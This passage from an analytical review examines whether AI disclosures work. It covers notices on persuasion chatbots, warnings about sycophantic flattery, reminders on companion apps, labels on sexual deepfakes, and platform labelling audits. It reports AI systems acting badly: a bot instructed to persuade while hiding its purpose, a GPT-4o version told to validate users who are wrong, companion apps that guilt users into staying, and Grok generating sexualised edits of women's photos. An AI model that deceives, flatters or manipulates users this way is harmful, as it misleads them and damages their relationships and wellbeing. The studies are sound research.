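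People in the experiment who knew the chatbot was an AI still moved by more than 12 points, which shows that a chatbot can be very persuasive without any confusion about its identity. AI-identity notices may be more useful where people are often wrong about whether the speaker is an AI, such as when they hear a synthetic voice on the telephone or read a social media account that argues about housing like an ordinary neighbour. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results do not apply to content in feeds.

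### Disclosing the purpose

The fuller notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, or about 52%, compared with the AI-identity notice. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues. Only 79.1% of the group remembered the statement of purpose afterwards. For people who took it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of 8.6 points, or about 65%, but this assumes the notice had no effect on anyone who later forgot it.

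Participants who read the bot's instructions learned about its purpose. The instructions made it behave like a well-informed conversation partner, but these participants treated it more as an advocate for one side. Their awareness that it was trying to persuade them was 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they reported arguing against it more in their heads. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice, and they were not angry. This fits an established theory in marketing research that people defend themselves against persuasion when they recognise it.

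The notice disclosed several things at once, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Participants may have become wary because they read that the bot was meant to change their opinion. Or the line about concealment may have mattered most, since people tend to distrust anyone who has orders to hide something. A campaign bot with no such orders would display a much milder notice, which might have a much milder effect. Researchers could test these explanations by telling one group about the bot's purpose, another about its method, and a third about its orders to conceal.

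The effect may also fade with repetition. Participants read one notice, for at least ten seconds, before one conversation. Someone who sees such a notice every day may start to dismiss it without reading it, like a request to accept cookies. There is some evidence that people overlook AI notices. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on finance, health and AI-generated information, and found that a banner above AI content influenced participants no more than having no disclaimer, with average ratings of 3.11 and 3.12. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more. These results concern inattention and misreading rather than habituation, which would take weeks of repeated exposure to measure.

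A notice of purpose also depends on an honest operator. An inspector can check the simple claim that a chatbot is an AI, but a purpose is easier to describe misleadingly. A property developers' lobby could describe its bot as "here to answer your questions about housing", which would be true but incomplete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to label political advertisements and name the sponsor. An auditor could compare a notice with the bot's written instructions, but this would not help if the slant came from the model's training, which may leave no written evidence. A foreign influence operation would ignore the rule.

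Complying with disclosure rules would hurt honest campaigns. Participants who learned the bot's purpose considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Campaigns might respond by giving up covert persuasion, which would be a benefit, or by leaving out the notice.

### Persuasion by accurate argument

All this assumes that less persuasion is better, and that assumption needs a reason. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had AI models check the 12,681 factual claims that their bot made, and the models rated 95.7% of them accurate. If someone supports a policy more after hearing true and relevant facts about it, it is hard to say how she was harmed.

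A case built on true facts can still mislead. A bot that argues for rent control can describe the tenants who keep their homes and never mention the flats that don't get built. Participants heard only one side, and the operator chose which. Across thousands of conversations, public opinion would move towards whoever paid for the most bots, even if none of the bots made a false claim. Leaflets are one-sided too, but readers know that leaflets are meant to persuade them and discount them accordingly. The notice of purpose gave participants the chance to do the same. The comparison therefore shows that persuasion is not a harm in itself, but it does not excuse hiding the purpose.

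*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) points to a drawback of any notice that makes people more resistant to persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade participants of the view held by most academic economists while remaining truthful. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

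Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, but by only 0.86 points (28% less) with it. Among people who had been strongly convinced of the misconception, 34.4% completely reversed their view without the warning, compared with 22.1% with it. Like the notice of purpose, the warning made people argue back, in this case in defence of a misconception.

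Ideally, a notice would make bad arguments less persuasive without weakening good ones. The AI labels that Altay and Gilardi tested lowered ratings of true and false headlines equally. It is not yet known whether notices that state a chatbot's purpose do better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's bot was nearly always accurate, so their experiment could not show whether forewarned readers become better at spotting false claims or just harder to persuade. Giving some participants a bot that invents statistics would help answer this.

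### Warnings about flattery

Chatbots can also influence people through *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and take their side even when those users are wrong. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister and asks a sycophantic chatbot for advice will probably hear that she behaved reasonably. Earlier experiments found that such advice makes people less willing to reconcile.

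*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning helps. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. A second group saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third group was warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to damage relationships and well-being.

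The plain AI-identity notice again made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings reduced participants' trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably make participants less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. With the two stronger warnings, participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals include a fall of about 0.2, so the warnings may have had a small effect. The result for making amends is more discouraging, because the strongest warning barely changed participants' willingness to do so. Everyone in the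 experiment talked to the sycophantic bot rather than a more balanced one, so nobody can calculate what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed.

These warnings had little effect, whereas the notice of purpose halved persuasion. One difference is what they told people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants what the bot had been instructed to do in the conversation they were about to have. A reader who sees a banner saying that a chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong can still conclude that she is right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A more direct test would tell participants that the bot had been instructed to take their side whatever they had done.

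The other difference is that flattery is pleasant. The warnings did not make people feel any less understood, validated or cared for, and flattery may influence people through those feelings. A compliment can cheer someone up even if she suspects the speaker says it to everyone. Some of the harm also falls on people who never see the warning, such as the sister who does not get an apology. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how the models behave, for instance by having them ask questions or describe the other person's point of view before reassuring the user.

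### Reminders on companion apps

Lawmakers have relied on AI-identity notices most heavily for companion chatbots, although the users of these apps are among the people least likely to mistake a chatbot for a human. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companion services to tell users at least once every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The notice must also say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", as Higley (2026) reports in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*. *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the duty covers users of all ages. Companies that break the law risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

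California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires disclosure, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, its additional notifications are for users the company knows to be minors. Both states require companies to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services, which can help users whatever they believe about the chatbot.

Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* reports that New York's reminder is meant to interrupt the process by which users develop feelings for an AI. The reminder might correct a user's belief, or it might only provide a pause in which the user notices how late it is. A message that didn't mention AI could provide the same pause. The three-hour interval limits both effects, because a user who chats for forty minutes every evening might never reach it.

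New York's sentence about emotion does more than a plain AI-identity notice, because it also contradicts the belief that a companion misses its user. A North Carolina bill would go further. According to Tech Policy Press, it would require a disclosure that companions are statistical models, are not sentient and do not experience emotions such as love. If attachment depends on false beliefs about what the chatbot feels, this kind of notice is more likely to reduce it than "you are talking to an AI".

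When people first meet a chatbot, their attachment seems to depend partly on whether they believe it is human. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people do a text version of an exercise that psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. In emotional conversations, the AI's answers created more closeness than those of real people, but only when participants thought the AI was human. A notice would therefore matter to someone who mistook a chatbot for a person on a dating site. But a single exercise with a stranger only slightly resembles the situation of people who download a companion app, since they have chosen an AI.

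PsyPost reports a study in which people opened up more to a chatbot with a human name and introduction, even when they suspected it was a bot, though the effects were not large. If the finding holds, a company could display the required reminder that its chatbot is an AI and undo part of the reminder's effect by giving the chatbot a human name, a face and a childhood story.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, think the reminders may not work at all. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper in which they reviewed the case for reminders. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know their companions are not human. For some, this knowledge is part of the appeal. A teenager may tell a chatbot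 what she would never tell a classmate, because software will not laugh at her or repeat it at school. Confiding in someone tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder that no human is listening could encourage the closeness that legislators want to prevent.

One of the largest trials so far suggests that companion-style conversations can do harm even without deception about identity. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots over 28 days, while the other half lived as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness and lower life satisfaction than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. They had been instructed to talk to an AI, so a notice that the chatbot was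 an AI would have given them no new information. People who seek out a companion themselves may react differently from these participants, who were following a researcher's request.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found no overall effect on people's social lives after 21 days. This is consistent with the French trial's result, because the smaller trial had 183 participants and would probably have missed any effect much below 0.4 standard deviations. The French trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.05. In the smaller trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it influenced their relationships more. A reminder that made the chatbot seem less human might therefore weaken both its good and bad effects. But perhaps being more affected by the chatbot led people to see it as more humanlike.

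Some of the harm may come from features that disclosing AI identity does not address. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, describes companions that act needy, so that users feel obliged to check on them every day. Harvard's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports that many companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure, which can increase engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The sycophancy experiment gives reason to doubt that a notice of purpose would be enough to counter this pressure. Legislators could also ban the tactic, which would protect users who skip the notice.

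Reminders that a chatbot is AI might themselves cause harm. Some users take comfort from a companion chatbot but are sad that it is not real, which researchers call the "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that someone who feels she has nobody else will feel lonelier each time the app reminds her that it is not a person, and that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Their argument draws on studies of how users feel about their companions, not on experiments with reminders, so the size of this risk is unknown.

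Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders that a chatbot is an AI to emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment grows. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be most harmful in those conversations and less harmful in lighter ones. Both could be right, in which case reminders would do the most to weaken attachment in the same conversations where they hurt users most.

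Nobody appears to have published a trial of periodic reminders among people who already use companion apps, although New York has required such reminders since November 2025. A company could randomly assign users to different wordings and intervals, within what the law allows, and measure attachment, time with friends and distress over several months. The researchers would need to report results for isolated users separately, because a small average benefit could hide serious harm to a few of them.

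## Surveys and interviews on labelled sexual deepfakes

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfakes made without the consent of the person shown. Participants judged sexual deepfakes just as harshly when a label said they were fictional, but labelling non-sexual deepfakes as fictional made them seem substantially less wrongful. They were also more lenient towards non-sexual videos that did not show something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use.

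The label changed participants' opinion of the non-sexual videos but not of the sexual ones. They evidently read and understood it, so the difference can't be explained by their overlooking it. They seem to have regarded a fake video of someone taking drugs mainly as a lie about that person, which does little damage if nobody believes it, whereas in the sexual videos they objected to something other than the lie.

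In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate pictures without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. This result alone doesn't show whether their judgment depends on viewers mistaking the fake for a real picture, but the result on labels suggests that it does not. Kugler and Pace conclude that American courts should treat bans on sexual deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate pictures, and leave most other deepfakes to defamation law. Their participants overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers, so public opinion largely supported the senators who wrote that labels do not mitigate the harm of sexual deepfakes.

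However, the participants were bystanders, and the result on labels concerns wrongfulness, not harm. A label might halve a woman's distress without improving anyone's opinion of the man who made the video, so the study cannot provide a value for d. The label may also have had little room to change the ratings, since participants thought sexual deepfakes extremely harmful. Someone who would rate an unlabelled video worse than the scale allows may give a labelled one the same worst rating, despite thinking it slightly less bad.

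Later experiments on sexual deepfakes have varied who is in the picture, who made it and why, but none appears to have repeated the comparison between labelled and unlabelled ones.

### Imagining a fake of oneself

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The video showed the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. A stranger or an intimate partner had made it for entertainment, for sexual pleasure or to do harm. Each respondent judged three of the 18 combinations.

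Respondents had to assume they would not know the video existed, so the scenario resembles Öhman's thought experiment about a deepfake that only its maker ever sees. Among the sexual videos, they objected least to one a partner made for sexual pleasure, but 82% still called making it somewhat or totally unacceptable. At least as many must have objected when the maker was a stranger. This supports Öhman's guess that most people would condemn the man in his example. But Brigham and colleagues did not guarantee that the video would stay secret, and one respondent accepted a partner's video only "as long as it doesn't get shared". Some of the others may have objected to the risk of a leak.

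Most respondents tolerated some fakes and some sexual images. Only 32% objected to a partner making a fake video of them playing a sport for entertainment. Of 154 people who had judged a partner's sexual deepfake, 116 thought it totally acceptable for a couple to make real intimate images by consent, but none thought the deepfake was totally acceptable. This fits Benn's view that pornography of someone requires that person's consent.

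Lack of consent was also the most common reason respondents gave for objecting to a video. Some were worried about their reputation, including one who wrote that a sexual act "will tarnish my image in the society". A few described an injury to their bodies, including one who wrote, "My body and how it looks belongs to me." A label might reassure the first respondent quoted here but would not address the second's objection.

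People cannot always predict how they would react to something that has never happened to them. Someone filling in a questionnaire may overestimate how upset she would be, or fail to imagine particular moments, such as the first day back at work. Brigham and colleagues also recruited their respondents from a single country, through an online panel of paid volunteers.

Two larger studies found that judgements depend on who is in the picture. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes overall, but they considered deepfakes of intimate partners less acceptable than those of celebrities, and were less critical of content made only for personal use than of content meant for distribution. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and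 colleagues (2026) showed nearly 2,000 adults in the same countries sexual deepfakes that were identical except for the victim's gender and race. According to *When Deepfakes Harm, Some Victims Are Taken Less Seriously*, participants in every country thought that women suffered more than men, both when the image was made and when it was shared.

### Attitudes and prevalence in ten countries

The broadest survey, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), covered 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. It asked whether people "shouldn't get upset" if someone made a fake video of them without permission, such as fake pornography. Respondents in every country tended to disagree strongly, with national averages from 1.4 to 1.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7.

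Respondents regarded fakes as somewhat less serious than real pictures. They rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to +2 (definitely). Sharing a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.27 points lower than sharing a real intimate picture without consent, and making one scored 0.56 points lower than filming or photographing someone without consent. Kugler and Pace's participants saw no difference in harm between fakes and real pictures. The two surveys asked different questions, and people can think two acts are equally harmful but want prison for only one of them.

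About 2.2% of respondents said that somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of them. This figure excludes still pictures, which most "nudify" apps produce, and anyone who never discovered the video. An earlier survey covered every kind of digitally altered sexual image, as well as threats to share one, and found that over 14% of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain had been victims. Most of the gap probably comes from the surveys' different definitions.

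Men in the ten-country survey were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had made such a video of them (1.6% against 0.7%). This is surprising because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that sexual images made without consent overwhelmingly target women and girls. The report may be counting images, while the survey counts people, so a site with thousands of videos of the same few actresses would add almost nothing to the survey's count but a great deal to the report's. Blackmailers also target men, who are likely to find out about the fake because the blackmailer sends it to them.

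A newer survey by Umbach and other colleagues found that 3.2% of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes and that 18.0% had viewed them, as Döring and Le (2026) report. In the 2023 survey, 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share them, but the two figures do not show how fast the practice is growing. The researchers chose the three countries because of their high deepfake pornography traffic and asked about any "fake or digitally altered" sexual image, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*.

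All of these surveys were of adults, but some of the most worrying reports come from schools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, schools have found pupils using nudify apps to make and share pornographic pictures of their classmates, mostly girls. The report cites a small study in which 17 American educators expressed increasing concern. This evidence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. A label would often be redundant here, because pupils who share such a picture will usually know which app made it.

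### Victims who fear that others will believe the image

Interviews with victims show the injury more directly than surveys of bystanders do. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia. Several victims described harm that depended on somebody believing the image was real.

Taylor (all names are pseudonyms) was at work when people began messaging her about an account on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content. Someone had opened it in her name and filled it with her own pictures and pictures of her face on another woman's naked body. Zara's friend threatened to make naked pictures of her, send them round and say she had sent them to him. He pointed out that "no one would know" they were fake. Lincoln refused to pay a blackmailer, who then sent one of Lincoln's friends a fake naked selfie of him. A label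 that everyone saw and trusted would have removed most of the force of the threat against Zara and shown Taylor's acquaintances that the account was not hers.

Labels are less useful when people may see the picture years later without the label. In *I Was Deepfaked by a Classmate*, a woman describes how a male classmate deepfaked a photograph of her and her girlfriends celebrating the end of their exams. Anyone who knows the women can tell that the bodies are wrong, but she is afraid that the picture will resurface, and wonders whether an employer or her grandparents would realise that it was fake.

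A trusted label could be especially valuable where victims cannot easily speak for themselves. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women. One, who had travelled widely in Bangladesh for her work, said that most people there did not know deepfakes were possible. Another said that sex was so taboo that she would not know how to begin explaining a fake to her parents. A label could leave her with less to explain. Sultana and colleagues recommend context-sensitive labels and statements from third parties, so that a woman can dispute a picture without discussing it in public.

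### Injuries among people who know it is fake

Sultana and colleagues also report that people blame and punish women even for content they know to be fake. Their longest example is Riya, a 23-year-old student well known on campus for her outspokenness. Fellow students circulated explicit images with her face on them. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to abandon her studies. Sultana and colleagues do not report whether her mother or the organisations thought the images were real, so it is unclear whether the example supports their claim or how much a label would have helped her.

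Another participant's remark about the police is better evidence. She said that when a woman reports a fake video of herself, officers look at her as if it were her fault, and sometimes ask why she put her photos on social media. An officer who asks this has accepted that the video is fake and blames her anyway. Döring and Le connect such blame to a sexual double standard, under which a fabricated image can ruin a woman's reputation but has no equivalent effect on a man's. One of the Bangladeshi women said that people would excuse a boy in such a video because he was "just a boy".

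Some of the victims in Australia received the image from the person who had made it. Kim's abuser sent hers to her and to people she knew. He can hardly have been trying to deceive Kim herself into thinking the picture was real. Stella thought her former partner wanted to humiliate her in front of her family because she was leaving him, and said "it was about control". A label would not have changed what these women learned from the pictures about the men who sent them and what those men were prepared to do.

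Being viewed can also harm the person depicted. In a law journal article, Stall quotes Breeze Liu, whose friend discovered Liu's face on pornographic images. Liu looked at the number of views and saw "how many people have violated you". She felt such shame that she no longer wanted to live. For her, every viewer added to the harm, whether or not they were fooled. In every country that Umbach and colleagues surveyed, respondents rated viewing sexual deepfakes as the behaviour least deserving of punishment, on average 0.68 points below sharing them. The public may therefore be underestimating a part of the harm that labels do not prevent.

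Deepfakes also damage the perpetrator's relationships with people other than the victim. Döring and Le quote a Reddit post by a woman who discovered that her boyfriend was making deepfake pornography of her friends and family. She knew every picture was fake because she knew who had made them. The quotation comes from a study of 134 Reddit posts by victims, perpetrators and bystanders. Culture Reframed, an organisation concerned with the harms of pornography, cites the study's finding of profound emotional and relational harm to everyone involved. People who post on Reddit about such an experience are probably more upset, or more in need of advice, than those who don't.

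The perpetrators' accounts suggest that many never relied on deception. Louis said that his friends were in awe of his pictures and asked how he had made them, so they knew the pictures were fake. For an audience like this, an AI label would acknowledge the maker's skill. Luca made images of male friends in sexual acts with other men for their stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts.

Idris had made sexual images of a friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". He thought it was harmful to make an image look real and spread it to ruin someone's reputation, but harmless when it was "clearly done as a joke", a distinction much like the disclaimer defence. Flynn and colleagues interpret such remarks as a way of avoiding guilt. They did not interview Idris's friend, but they did interview Emilia, who had a fake naked picture of her shared by AirDrop. She thought it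 was meant as a joke and did not think its maker had meant to destroy her, but said it "wasn't funny at all".

*How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* (Fisher, January 2026) described severe distress among women whose photographs the chatbot Grok had altered to make them appear undressed, even though viewers knew the images were fake.

Most sexual deepfakes have a second victim, the pornographic performer whose body appears under someone else's face. Döring and Le point out that these performers are neither asked for permission nor paid, and that research has largely ignored them. A label saying that the face is fake doesn't help the performer, because the body is real. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* reports that 321 participants thought the act equally criminal whether the victim's face or body had been used, though they differed in how much blame and harm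 they assigned.

These accounts show that both kinds of injury occur, but not how common either is or how much of one woman's distress a label would have removed. Flynn and colleagues recruited participants through a company that invited people on its database. Thirty-three said they qualified, and 25 took part. Victims who could not bear to talk about the experience would have stayed away, as would those who had forgotten about it. Participants sometimes played down what had happened. Talia, for example, questioned whether her abuser was really a bad person, since he had never hit her.

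Researchers could estimate d more accurately by asking victims which people they believe were fooled, and how their distress changed when those people learned the truth. A victim whose employer first believed a picture and then accepted that it was fake could compare the two situations from experience. Her answer would still be rough, because distress fades with time and an employer's apology may comfort her in ways that a label would not.

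### Strong support for labels

The public strongly supports labels, though it does not think they excuse sexual deepfakes. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of Americans agreed that AI-generated content on social media should carry clear labels and watermarks, and 4% disagreed. Ipsos ran the survey online in August 2025.

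This is consistent with Kugler and Pace's results, because the question covered AI content of every kind. Most such content is not sexual, and a person who wants to know whether a flood video is genuine has good reason to want a label on it. Kugler and Pace's participants thought that a label made a substantial difference to non-sexual deepfakes. People can want AI content labelled in general and also want sexual deepfakes removed.

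In the Boston University survey, 84% of respondents also agreed that people's voices and likenesses should be protected, by law or otherwise, from unauthorised AI copies, and 81% wanted platforms to have to remove unauthorised deepfakes, as they do with pirated music. Since 84% supported labels, at least 65% must have supported both labels and removal. Most Americans therefore do not see labels as a substitute for taking a deepfake down. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly notes that identifying intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm.

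Respondents to the Boston University survey read a series of appealing statements, none of which mentioned drawbacks such as labels that make accurate content less credible or removal rules that catch satire. Support would probably be lower if they had to choose between measures or accept those drawbacks. The survey also did not ask whether a platform that has labelled a sexual deepfake should be free to leave it up. Kugler and Pace's results suggest that few people would say yes.

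## Audits and cases from platforms in use

Most Americans want AI content labelled, but platforms label only some of it. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published the results of a three-week test on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its reporters uploaded 516 posts containing AI-made images or videos, and the platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share of images, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

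The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test from the same month, with a worse result. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that the file carried a provenance record naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped out the provenance record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

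Platforms have improved since then. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second test, from March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested four platforms for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They uploaded 17 files from ten popular AI tools and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

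| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The two columns are based on different files, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of progress. Each September figure is also based on 8 to 17 uploads, so a single file would change it by 6 to 13 percentage points.

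Whether a platform labels a picture depends a good deal on which tool made it. In the March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some pictures from Meta's AI that Instagram recognised. Platforms mostly look for signals that the AI tool left in the file, and these signals differ between tools. Of the 17 files in the September test, 15 carried signals that the researchers could find with free software, so most misses happened because a platform did not read or act on a signal.

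Viewers will not see every label a platform applies. In a larger sample of public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, one or two taps away. These count towards coverage, c, but few people scrolling through a feed will notice them, so n is probably close to zero for these labels.

Provenance records are still usually lost after upload. When the researchers downloaded their own uploads in September, most of the original signals were gone. The only ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can detect, including watermarks embedded in the picture. A journalist who finds a suspicious video on one of these platforms may therefore learn that an AI tool made it, but will seldom find the record of where it came from.

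### The selection problem

In test uploads, auditors leave every signal in place for the platforms to find, so the results show how platforms treat files that nobody has tried to disguise. Someone who means to deceive can remove the signals or choose a tool that adds none, and will not tick the "AI-generated" box. This creates a *selection problem*, in which labels are likely to be rarest where d, the share of a harm that depends on deception, is highest.

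Average coverage is misleading when open mockery is labelled more often than hoaxes. Suppose 100 fake posts do equal amounts of harm, and d is the share of a post's harm that depends on deception. Fifty are hoaxes with a d of 0.9, and 20% of them carry a label. The other 50 are open mockery with a d of 0.1, and 80% of them carry a label. Average coverage is 50% and the average d is 0.5, so multiplying the averages suggests that labels remove 25% of the harm if everyone notices and believes them. Under the same assumption, labels actually remove 18% of the harm from the hoaxes and 8% from the mockery, or 13% overall. Labelling more of the mockery would raise average coverage but hardly reduce the harm.

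Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in August 2026. They found some by searching for contentious topics, with words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and others by searching for AI-related words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They examined 500 posts by hand and found 43 deepfakes among those on contentious topics. Platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43 (33%). Labels were much more common on posts from the AI-related searches, where creators had often announced that they used AI.

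Creators' intentions may not explain the whole difference, since a caption containing "madewithai" might also help a platform's software detect the content. The 33% is based on only 43 deepfakes, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. More fundamentally, the researchers could count only the fakes they recognised. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to carry an AI label. Nobody knows how many equally convincing fakes had no label, and those are the most likely to deceive people.

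Disclosure appears even rarer among posts that other users have already challenged. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied posts on X to which users had attached Community Notes, short corrections written by volunteers. According to a summary by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated content, but only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. This comparison exaggerates how rarely people disclose AI use, because nobody needs to correct a post whose author has already said it is fake. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that the most common kind of misleading picture or video was still one with a false caption, and an AI label cannot help when the picture or video itself is genuine.

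Platforms give deceivers little reason to change their behaviour. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' written rules, found that only a few platforms do more than add the missing label when a user breaks a disclosure rule. On the others, a user caught not disclosing is hardly worse off than one who disclosed at the start.

Even respectable companies leave AI labels off their advertisements. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements by 509 brands. Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI content, flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of those 3,379 files disclosed it. Detection software makes mistakes, but even if half the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%. Some of these advertisers may have had no legal duty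 to disclose, and they had a commercial reason not to, because labels tend to make viewers more sceptical.

Ding and Suresh (2025) report in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that makers of sexual deepfakes often add a watermark, an "AI-generated" label or a caption saying that the picture does not show the real woman. One maker argued that women could avoid any damage by saying that the picture was fake. The maker loses nothing by labeling the picture, because his audience does not need it to be real, and the label may even help him feel that he has done no harm.

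### A fraud by video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

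If the employee had known that the faces were fake, Arup would have kept its money, so d is close to 1. But the criminals controlled the pictures and had no reason to label them. None of the audits covers this situation, because the deepfake was never posted on a public platform. A phone call to head office before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud without anyone having to detect a deepfake.

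The FBI first reported losses from AI-related scams separately in its figures for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, which is about $40,000 per complaint and roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all online crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI thinks the totals may be too low because victims do not always know that a criminal used AI. The totals also include scams with AI-written profiles and forged documents, so they do not measure losses from deepfakes alone.

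Regulators seem to have accepted that labels will not stop such criminals. In a press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Some of these use AI to make public figures appear to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities, make scams easier to report and share warnings with banks. Its examples do not include AI labels. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

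### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the edited images in the same thread. Anyone reading the thread could see the original photograph, the request and Grok's answer, so there was little doubt that the edited image was fake.

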